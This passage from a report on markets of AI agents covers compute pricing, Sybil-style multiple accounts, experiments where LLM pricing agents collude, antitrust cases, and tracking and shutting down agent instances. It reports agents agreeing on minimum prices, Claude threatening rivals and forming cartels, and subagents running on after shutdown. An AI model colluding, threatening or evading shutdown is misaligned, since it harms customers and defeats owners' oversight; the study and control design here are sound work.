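Small customers also paid more per chip. Until November, SpaceX charged them $15 to $15.50 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It then cut the price to between $10 and $12. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* describes the new price as closer to what large customers already paid. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk said that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large, well-connected ones. Musk both rents out chips and wants to rent more, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, the premium that small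 customers pay has begun to reverse.

Most small owners of agents, however, buy tokens instead of renting chips, and token prices can fall while chip rents rise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that rents for one Blackwell chip rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%.

A low token price is of little use to an owner who has reached a usage limit. In April, GitHub limited the use of its coding assistant and gave high concurrency as one reason, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Such limits directly affect owners who run many copies at once. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by the analyst Nick Patience, found that in the previous 30 days, limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini.

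Providers loosen usage limits when they get more chips. After Anthropic rented a SpaceX data centre, it doubled the amount of Claude Code that paying customers could use in five hours, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* describes. It also stopped tightening the limits for individual subscribers at busy times.

### Keeping the strongest model

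A provider can decide who gets its best model and how many copies they get. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe, Morgan Stanley and others early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra consider that access an advantage over those companies' competitors.

The provider may gain even more by keeping a model for itself. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better internal models builds the next one sooner and pulls further ahead. This lasts only if progress doesn't become harder too quickly. The unreleased research model behind OpenAI's July incident shows that a provider can run many thousands of copies of a model that no customer can use.

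Holding a model back also costs money. If a customer would pay $100 a day more than an instance costs to run, a provider short of chips should keep that instance for its own work only if it gains more than $100 a day by doing so. A provider with spare chips might still refuse to rent the model out, because rivals could train their own models on its answers. But customers who can't get what they want may leave, so withholding a model is most profitable when no competitor has a comparable one. The Decoder reports, for example, that the head of the software company Retool preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because of Claude's outages.

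A provider in that position could also set prices that keep small firms out. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a supplier with market power. The supplier can charge a usage fee per unit of AI and an access fee per firm. Usage fees raise the cost of everything firms make with AI, while access fees reduce the number of firms that can afford to enter the market. An access fee of $50,000 a year would cost the large insurer 50 cents per claim and the small one $5, which is all the agent saves it on each claim. A long contract with a large minimum payment has much the same effect.

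A monopolist in the model usually charges both fees, and it raises one if a regulator caps the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools and requiring providers to treat similar customers alike, though they accept that safety may be a reason to restrict a powerful AI model. A rule on equal treatment would also have to cover how providers set usage limits, because equal prices and equal access wouldn't determine who has to wait when there aren't enough chips.

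## Many market participants with one owner or one model

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration correctly only if whoever calculates it knows which sellers are under common control. Suppose one firm controls a whole market through a hundred online shops with different names and equal sales. Treating each shop as a separate firm gives an index of 100, which suggests intense competition. The correct value is 10,000, the highest possible.

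Markets and public bodies count participants because the number is usually a sign of competition or public interest. Ten sellers give a customer ten chances of a fair price, and a thousand comments on a proposed rule suggest that a thousand people cared enough to write. Adding a false participant used to take a person's time, which limited how far anyone could inflate the count. An owner can now start a thousand instances of an agent and have each one open an account, write in its own style and answer a moderator's questions.

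Counting shops can also be misleading when they all have separate owners. If ten rival shops rent the same model, its copies may choose the same prices for the reasons given earlier, leaving the customer with fewer than ten independent offers. A search for hidden common owners would expose the firm with a hundred shops, but it would miss these ten rivals because they share only a model.

### One party posing as many

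*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem of one entity, such as a person or computer, presenting several identities as if each belonged to someone different. An identity here is a name or code by which others know an entity. The paper is about networks that spread a job or a file over several computers so that no single one can spoil it. The extra copies give no protection if those computers are really one.

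Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. The proofs are short, and they cover the main ways a site might screen newcomers by itself:

- The site can demand work, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with k times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pose as k participants. A puzzle that an old laptop can solve won't stop an owner with the power of 10,000 laptops from creating 10,000 identities.
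- If newcomers take the test at different times, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each one.
- The site can admit anyone whom q existing members vouch for. An attacker who already holds q identities can then vouch for as many more as it likes.

Suppose a system works as long as no more than 30% of its identities are dishonest. If each dishonest participant can pose as ten, the system can tolerate only 3% of participants being dishonest.

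Many websites have tested newcomers by asking them to do things that take human attention, such as reading distorted letters, filling in a profile or replying to a message. Attention was unusually evenly distributed, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. Agents let an owner buy it by the token, so it becomes as unequal as computing power. Researchers have found few ways around Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either proposed certifying identities, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

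### Tickets, reviews, consultations and free quotas

If a theatre sells 2,000 tickets with a limit of four per account, an owner with 500 accounts can buy them all. This happened on a smaller scale before agents were common. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that a reseller had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six. US law has banned getting around such limits since 2016, but a seller still has to notice that one owner controls the accounts.

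Shoppers treat 300 reviews as 300 experiences of a product. If a marketplace accepts reviews only from buyers, posting 300 reviews of a $5 product requires $1,500 in purchases. This resource test costs a cheating seller less than it costs anyone else, because a seller that buys its own product gets most of the money back.

Individuals were posing as many commenters in public consultations long before language models could write well. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal plan for internet regulation were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Officials can delete identical letters, but instances can word each letter differently. Similar wording is also weak evidence of a common owner, since two strangers who ask the same model for help may submit nearly the same text. The damage is limited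 because US agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so repeating an argument should not give it more weight. Somebody still has to read or sort the letters.

Free quotas are easier to exploit because nothing needs to look original. If a service gives each account 20 free requests a day, a thousand accounts get 20,000. The service pays for them and may respond by cutting everyone's quota.

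A market can be flooded without any false identities. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes employers who receive several times as many job applications as before because applying now takes so little effort. Each applicant may be a real person with one account. A system that reliably matched accounts to people would not reduce the number of applications. Reducing it would require a limit or a price on applications.

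### Rules that look behind the account

For decades, financial regulators have dealt with traders who use several accounts. In a wash trade, a trader buys from itself, so others see trading activity although ownership hasn't changed. US law bans doing this deliberately. Two instances of an agent working for the same owner could do it by accident, for example if one sells shares to raise cash while the other decides to buy them.

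FINRA, which regulates US brokers, generally accepts unintentional trades between a firm's own orders. But it requires firms to have procedures for preventing a pattern of such trades by a single algorithm or related ones, and copies of one agent would probably count as related. Many exchanges also let a firm put the same code on all its orders, and then cancel an order that would trade with another carrying that code.

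For this to work with agents, an owner would have to put its code on every instance's orders, including those of subagents that other instances start later. The code would also have to be the same at every broker the owner uses. Most online marketplaces have no such code, so an owner could build up a false sales history by having one instance buy from another. A ban that depends on intent is also hard to apply, because both instances may have acted without meaning to mislead anyone. FINRA's approach suits agents better because it makes the firm responsible for preventing the pattern.

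Position limits cap how many contracts one trader may hold, to prevent anyone from cornering a market. Under US futures rules, a trader's total includes positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%, with exemptions for some accounts that others manage independently. The total also includes the positions of anyone trading under an agreement with them.

An owner of many instances needs a running total of their holdings to obey such a rule. Suppose the limit is 600 contracts and 100 instances trade for one owner. If each checks only its own account and buys ten, every account is far below the limit, but together they hold 1,000. The owner could make every instance reserve contracts from a shared total before buying, but this could create the kind of queue that slowed Cursor's agents. Giving each instance a fixed allowance of six contracts avoids the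 queue, but then no instance can use what another leaves over.

These rules add up accounts by who controls them, which is right for one owner with many instances. They would not combine the accounts of 5,000 unrelated traders whose agents, all rented from one provider, decide to buy the same contract on the same morning. The provider didn't choose those trades and doesn't own the contracts, yet the price moves as if one huge trader had placed the orders.

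### Why an owner can't conspire with itself

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one for this purpose.

A supplier had agreed to build a mill for Independence Tube, a new maker of steel tubing, but pulled out after a warning letter from Copperweld. A jury found that Copperweld had conspired with its own subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected that finding because the two companies shared a single interest, like a team of horses with one driver. Setting up a subsidiary instead of an internal department changes a company's legal form but doesn't add an independent decision-maker to the market.

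By the same reasoning, instances that all serve one owner probably count as one actor. They are even less separate than a subsidiary, which has its own assets and can sign contracts. Occasional conflict between them, such as the one among Anthropic's three instances over a programming language, shouldn't change this, because departments of a company also disagree without becoming competitors.

A firm that runs ten online shops, each managed by an instance, can have all ten charge the same price without breaking cartel law (Section 1 of the Sherman Act). Section 2, on monopolies, applies to a firm acting alone only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it, so it is unlikely to apply if the ten shops make up 15% of the market. Hiding the common ownership can still be illegal for other reasons. An owner who submits five bids for a public contract and presents them as coming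 from competitors may be committing fraud, even if nobody conspired.

Rivals can't gain the same protection by sharing an agent. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that 32 football teams could still conspire even though they sold their logo rights through a jointly run company, because each team remained an independent centre of decision-making with its own interests. Two hotels that hand their pricing to one jointly owned agent would probably still count as separate firms.

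### Rivals that rent the same model

Anthropic put three to eight agents into a game where each bought goods at the same wholesale price, resold them and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Such an agreement between agents working for competing firms would be a cartel. When the agents had no direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

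Matching prices alone don't prove that customers paid too much, because identical sellers that compete strongly also end up charging the same price. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't report how far the prices were above wholesale. The business training described earlier, which made Claude threaten its rivals, also led it to form illegal cartels, according to Anderson.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set their own prices in each of 300 periods. The agents saw both prices and their own sales and profits, but couldn't communicate and didn't know how demand worked. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing suggested cooperating. In both versions of the experiment, with 21 runs each, prices ended up above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own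 price alone.

A small change in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions warned against actions that would reduce profitability, total profits came close to those of a monopolist owning both firms. Prices and profits were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. To test whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set a higher price. In their 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

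#### Does mixing models help?

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If seller i charges p_i, its share of potential sales is

e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p_j)/0.25) over all four sellers)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 per period. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20. But if three sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, the one that cuts earns 0.34 and the others fall to 0.08. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut, and all four can earn 0.20 only if none does.

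The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured in the last 50 of 200 periods. Each market ran 20 times.

| Sellers | Share of the gap captured | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
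| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers left, which is no better for customers than collusion. Copies of two of the models also opened at identical prices in every run, with every Claude seller starting at 2.50 and every Gemini seller at 3.00. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and the sellers earned less than half what they would have earned by competing.

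Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Sellers captured 31% of the gap across all the mixed markets, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. Sellers did much worse in the market with one of each model, but that result isn't statistically significant after Lee's correction for multiple comparisons. A competition authority therefore can't assume that rivals with different models will compete.

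Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that differences in sellers' goals and data lowered prices more than differences in model size. Two agents built on DeepSeek-R1 that both aimed at long-run profit charged 22% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent aimed only at immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one hardly changed the markup. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

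Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% above the competitive price, so the number of sellers at which collusion breaks down depends on the model. It may also depend on how a firm uses the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents sold identical products. Agents that set a new price every period after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents used a summary of past results to choose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 periods. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

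*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and only partly reproduced the result. The wording of the instructions again changed prices, but the effect was weaker. With the wording that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

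Some evidence comes from real markets, though it involves older pricing software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Shared pricing tools in court

Cartel law generally requires an agreement, and rivals that separately rent a model haven't obviously made one. US courts have begun to address this in cases about software that recommends hotel room prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels. It held that the claim needed to show more than several competitors buying licences from one supplier and prices then rising. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined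 to review the decision in April, while companies faced dozens of similar cases.

In July 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a claim about the same software at Atlantic City casino hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the outcomes differed mainly because of what the customers alleged. The Atlantic City customers alleged that each hotel gave the software private, current data on prices and occupancy, that the software used this data to advise competitors, and that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. The Las Vegas customers hadn't alleged that the software pooled private data, and on appeal they had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with each other.

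The Atlantic City ruling only allows the case to go ahead, so the customers still have to prove their allegations. The court stressed that using a pricing algorithm isn't wrong in itself, and it distinguished the alleged data sharing from rivals merely using identical spreadsheets or formulas. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the Las Vegas ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that such software can raise prices.

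Rivals that rent a general-purpose model look more like the Las Vegas hotels, as long as their data stays separate. Sharing a model doesn't by itself let one hotel's instance learn another's occupancy. That would change if the provider gave the instances a common memory or trained a later version on both hotels' records. A firm that lets its agent set prices without human approval follows every recommendation the agent makes, which could count against the firm if the agent uses rivals' private data.

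If the agents keep prices high without sharing anything, as in most of the experiments, cartel law may have no agreement to punish. Garra tried other measures in simulation. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. Deducting the damages sellers could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller worked best, but that seller set its prices at random, and a copy of the same agent might have charged high prices too.

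### Identity checks, fees and limits

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system from the World Foundation that scans a person's iris and lets that person prove uniqueness through an app without revealing a name. It would suit a consultation or a ticket sale that allows one entry per person. But a person can prove uniqueness and then let an agent use the account or sell others access to it. The system also excludes people who can't reach a scanner or don't want to use one, and nobody can replace an iris if the data leaks. Iris scans can't verify companies, so markets in which firms trade need another method.

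Fees work without checking anyone's identity. Shahidi and colleagues point to Cloudflare, an internet company that lets websites charge automated visitors for each page they read, and suggest that social networks might charge for each post. Fees make sense where every action uses something up, as with the congestion described earlier, because an owner who pays for the delay it causes does no harm by using many accounts. They make much less sense for a consultation. At $1 a comment, a company can submit 10,000 comments for $10,000, which is little if the proposed rule would cost it millions, but the fee may keep a poor person from commenting at all.

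Refundable deposits favour the rich even more, though they seem fairer. If a ticket site holds $50 per account for a week, an owner with 1,000 accounts must put up $50,000, which costs about $48 in interest at 5% a year. If the site checks accounts one after another and returns each deposit immediately, the owner needs only $50 in total. Douceur makes the same point about tests run at different times.

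Charging more for each further action by the same owner would affect large owners most, but only if the site can identify them. If the nth ticket carries a fee of n dollars, ten tickets bought through one account cost $55 in fees, while ten bought through separate accounts cost $10. To allow four tickets per owner instead of four per account, the theatre would also need to link accounts through payment cards, addresses or official documents. It would then hold more personal data and could block the wrong people, such as students who share an address. Even so, this is better than banning agents altogether, which would hurt people who use them because they can't easily operate a website themselves.

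A rule on disclosure of common control would require owners to say which accounts are theirs. A marketplace could then combine the sales of related shops, and officials could group the comments that one company paid for. The rule would need audits and penalties because dishonest owners would not comply voluntarily. Public disclosure would also harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices.

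Enforcing most of the rules in this area requires knowing whether two accounts have the same owner, but not who the owner is. A trusted certifier could give each owner a different code for each marketplace, so that a marketplace could add up an owner's accounts without learning the owner's identity or what it did elsewhere. The certifier would still hold a record linking the codes to real owners, and both thieves and governments would want that record.

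## Keeping track of running copies and answering for them

An owner has to know which of its instances are running, be able to stop them, and answer for any damage they do. A company can manage its employees with a staff list that changes a few times a month, but a list of running instances can go out of date while someone is reading it.

### Why the list goes out of date

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to find every supplier contract that renews automatically this quarter. The agent acts as an orchestrator and starts 10 subagents, one for each department. Each of those starts 10 more, one for each folder of contracts. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 instances from one human request, and another generation would bring the total to 1,111. If the first instance starts at 9:05 and the last finishes at 9:40, a company that counts its instances only on the hour will miss all of them.

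The average number of instances running equals the number started per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one runs. A firm that starts ten instances a minute, each lasting ten minutes, has about 100 running at any time. If it lists them, ten minutes later it will still have about 100 running, but none of them will be on the list.

Some instances also run after the job is over. A subagent might schedule a nightly check of its folder, which keeps starting new instances after the subagent has ended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes another case, in which someone stops an orchestrator but its subagents keep running unnoticed.

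When many instances share a credential, such as a password or access key, it is hard to work out afterwards what each instance did. If all 111 log in to the contract archive through one account, the archive's records show a single user opening thousands of files. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Agents used shared accounts at 43% of their organisations, acted under a human user's identity at 31%, and had identities of their own at only 36%. Some organisations did more than one of these.

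Few companies say they have a full list of the AI systems or agents they run. IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026) found that 18% had a complete inventory of their AI systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% kept a real-time register of agents, and another 32% had records that weren't updated in real time. In the same survey, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their computing environments.

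Confidence in monitoring is a poor guide to whether an organisation knows about all its agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a survey of 418 professionals. Of these, 68% felt confident that they could monitor their agents, yet 82% of organisations had found agents they didn't know about. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in alarming results. But the surveys may understate the problem, because respondents are asked about agents rather than instances. A register with one line for "contract checker" could count as complete while 111 copies of it are running.

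### What to record for each instance

An owner can keep a current list of instances by having the program that starts them add an entry for each one before it runs. The table shows the entries for three of the 111 instances.

| | Orchestrator 0 | Subagent 4 | Subagent 4-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Purchasing manager | 0 | 4 |
| Task | Find contracts that renew this quarter | Check the transport department's contracts | Check folder 7 |
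| Permissions | Read all contracts, start instances, email the manager | Read transport contracts, start instances | Read folder 7 |
| Budget | $200 | $18 | $1.50 |
| End time | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:00 |

Each agent funds its subagents from its own budget, so the whole job can't cost more than the orchestrator's $200. The orchestrator gives $18 to each of its ten subagents and keeps $20. Each subagent gives $1.50 to each of its own ten and keeps $3. If each of the 111 instances had a separate limit of $200 instead, the total could reach $22,200 without any of them exceeding its limit.

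#### An identifier and a line of descent

When an agent runs as 111 copies, neither the model's name nor the user account is enough to identify a particular copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an identifier linked to information about it, much as an aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its maintenance history. The information could include past incidents, the company running the instance, and which other instances created it or were created by it. Someone who receives a harmful message from subagent 4-7 could then trace it to the orchestrator, and from there find the other 109 copies.

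An identifier is only useful if others can trust it. Chan and Kolt's group lists three ways to cheat: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one and claiming that a trusted company issued it, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Digital signatures deal with invented IDs, but preventing the misuse of genuine ones requires a link between the ID and what the instance sends. The group recommends only limited experiments for now, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and would still let instances without IDs use services.

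Like the marketplace codes described earlier, an identifier doesn't have to reveal the owner. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an instance or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. The purchasing department needs only local identifiers until an instance writes to a supplier.

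Some owners won't label their instances. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace these instances through the provider. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its records for the session containing that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them, and canaries that relied on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method needs the provider's records, so it is little help against someone running an open-weight model on their own machines.

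#### Permissions that narrow with each generation

A record of descent shows which agent passed a permission to which, but it doesn't stop a subagent from having all the orchestrator's permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. OAuth can record a chain of delegation, but it doesn't calculate a smaller set of permissions at each step.

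*AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents in which an orchestrator signs a token for each subagent, granting it only a subset of the orchestrator's own permissions. The orchestrator must also state in the token why it is delegating, and the token normally expires within minutes. By default, delegation can go three generations deep, but that wouldn't cap the number of instances. If every instance could start 100 others, one orchestrator and the three generations below it would total 1,010,101 instances.

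*AgentCap* (2026) describes how a system could check such a chain. When subagent 4-7 tries to open a file, the system starts with that instance's token and works back to the original permission. At each link it checks that the signature is valid, that the permissions have not widened, and that nobody has withdrawn the token. Any invalid link blocks the request, and the system never relies on an earlier check. Withdrawing subagent 4's token therefore cuts off its ten subagents too.

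*AIP* mostly relies on tokens expiring rather than on a way to withdraw them. This is simpler, but an instance with a ten-minute token that makes one request a second could make up to 600 more after the owner decides to cut it off. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a third approach, in which an intermediary holds the real credential and carries out permitted requests for the agent. An instance then has no password to copy into a file where a later instance could find it.

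Agents can still get around narrow permissions. Subagent 4-7 can't email a supplier, but it could ask an agent that can, and that agent may assume the request is legitimate. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission again at every important action, not just when the task begins. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the early proposals mostly agree on keeping the chain and narrowing permissions at each step, but cautions that there are too few sources to call this a settled consensus.

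#### Caps on number and spending

A cap on instances works best when the program that starts them enforces it, because each instance sees only its own part of the job. The owner needs one cap on how many run at once and another on how many start in total, since a few short-lived instances can keep starting replacements without ever exceeding the first cap. Reid and colleagues also suggest limits on how often instances call other services.

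A cap on how many instances can run at once can stall the job if waiting parents count towards it. In the contract example, the orchestrator and its 10 subagents take 11 places. A cap of 50 leaves 39 places for the hundred instances doing the reading, which finish in three rounds. With a cap of 11, no places are left, so the parents wait for instances that can never start.

### Standards and products in 2026

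The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most developed official project in this area. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked which existing standards could work for agents. The candidates included OAuth for permissions, SPIFFE for giving running programs a cryptographic identity, and SCIM for creating and removing identities across systems. The project's first phase covers agents inside organisations, where the owner controls the systems they use, but not agents from unknown outsiders.

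In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that companies often give short-lived agents long-lived credentials. Anyone who finds such a credential in a log or settings file can use it long after the agent has stopped running. Fisher and Galluzzo say the basic standards already exist for credentials that expire quickly and grant only limited access.

NIST followed this in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the owner can withdraw. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, and the practical guide hasn't been published yet.

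Companies already sell tools that keep an inventory of agents. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* (2026) describes a product that lists agents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and other platforms in one place. Dataiku says it finds every agent a company is running, but an agent on an employee's laptop may not report to any of those platforms. NIST warns that such local agents make a central register hard to keep.

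### Stopping a population

Stopping one instance in a chat window takes a key press. Stopping 111 takes several steps, and their order matters:

1. Block new starts, including scheduled jobs and automatic restarts. Otherwise an orchestrator may treat a stopped subagent as a crash and replace it.
2. Halt the instances that are running, following the record of descent from the orchestrator downwards.
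3. Withdraw their credentials, including any that they created or copied.
4. Search for programs they left running and for instances missing from the record.
5. Complete or reverse their unfinished work.

In an emergency, the owner may have to withdraw credentials first, because that limits the damage from instances it hasn't found yet. Reid and colleagues recommend making shutdown recursive, so that stopping an orchestrator also stops everything below it, and giving every instance a time limit in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach it.

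Many organisations rely on only part of this. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 49% of respondents to the January survey disable an agent's identity or withdraw its tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment where it runs. Disabling an identity doesn't stop an instance that has found another one, and shutting down the instance's computer doesn't cancel a token it has sent elsewhere or a job it has scheduled on another machine.

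In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include preparing ways to block, contain and terminate agents quickly, and restricting how an agent could relaunch itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's shutdown in July supports that advice, because it at first missed one version of the company's research model.

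#### When stopping everything does harm

Suppose 100 instances are taking payments. Each charges a customer and then records the payment, spending a tenth of its time between those two steps. If the owner stops all of them at the same moment, about ten customers will have paid without any record of it, and the next run may charge them again. Stopping one instance would leave at most one such case for a person to sort out.

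Stopping every instance also ends the service they provide. If agents answer a clinic's phones, patients will get no reply unless staff can take over, and a clinic that has relied on agents for a year may no longer have enough staff to do so. Some of the instances may be watching for faults or attacks, so stopping them leaves the owner with less warning of other problems.

An owner can avoid interrupting work by letting each instance finish its current step and giving it no new work. This suits a planned shutdown or a harmless fault, but it is risky when the instances are misbehaving, because they have time to do more damage or hand their work to a successor. The owner can also make a sudden stop safer in advance. For example, if each payment has a unique number and the payment system refuses to process the same number twice, the next run can repeat all unfinished payments under the same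 numbers without charging anyone twice.

How owners stop an instance should depend on what it is doing. They can immediately stop instances that only read contracts and lose nothing but some work. If an instance controls machinery, a person may need to take over first. Pausing a suspect instance and saving its state is better than deleting it, because its context may hold the only explanation of what it did.

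In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest rollback systems that undo an agent's actions. Such a system could restore a deleted file or cancel a bank transfer before it clears, but some actions can't be undone, such as telling a supplier a confidential price.

#### Recalling a faulty model

A provider that discovers a dangerous fault in a model can refuse to run it for anyone. But that would stop thousands of owners' instances at once, including those in the middle of a payment or answering a clinic's phones. To warn the right owners and phase out the model in order of risk, the provider needs to know which version each instance uses and what it does. Providers often don't know what an instance does, because owners write the instructions and connect the tools. Nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

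### Who answers for the damage

Suppose subagent 4-7 cancels a haulage company's contract by email, and the company loses money. The purchasing manager gave the instruction, the manager's employer is the owner, and the provider supplied the model. The subagent can't pay, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

#### The owner and the person who gave the instruction

In the law of agency, a person or company (the principal) answers for what another (the agent) does on its behalf and with its authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets automated programs form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. The employer may therefore be bound by what its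 instances agree to, though ordinary rules on mistake and authority can still matter.

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that an owner gains little by blaming the software. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

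A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has ruled out a similar defence since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else.

Treating instances as instruments leaves a gap in liability. An employer usually pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer took reasonable care. Someone injured by an instrument generally has to show that its owner was careless, for example in choosing, instructing or supervising it. A firm that replaces 100 employees with 100 instances might therefore be liable for fewer accidents. Courts could close the gap by treating instances like employees for this purpose, or by expecting more care from anyone who starts many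 of them.

The manager's own liability depends on the instruction they gave. A manager who told the agent to cancel a contract unlawfully could be personally liable, and the employer would usually be liable too, because the manager was doing their job. A manager who only asked for a list of contracts has a much better defence. The entry for subagent 4-7 would help to show which instruction the manager gave.

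#### The provider

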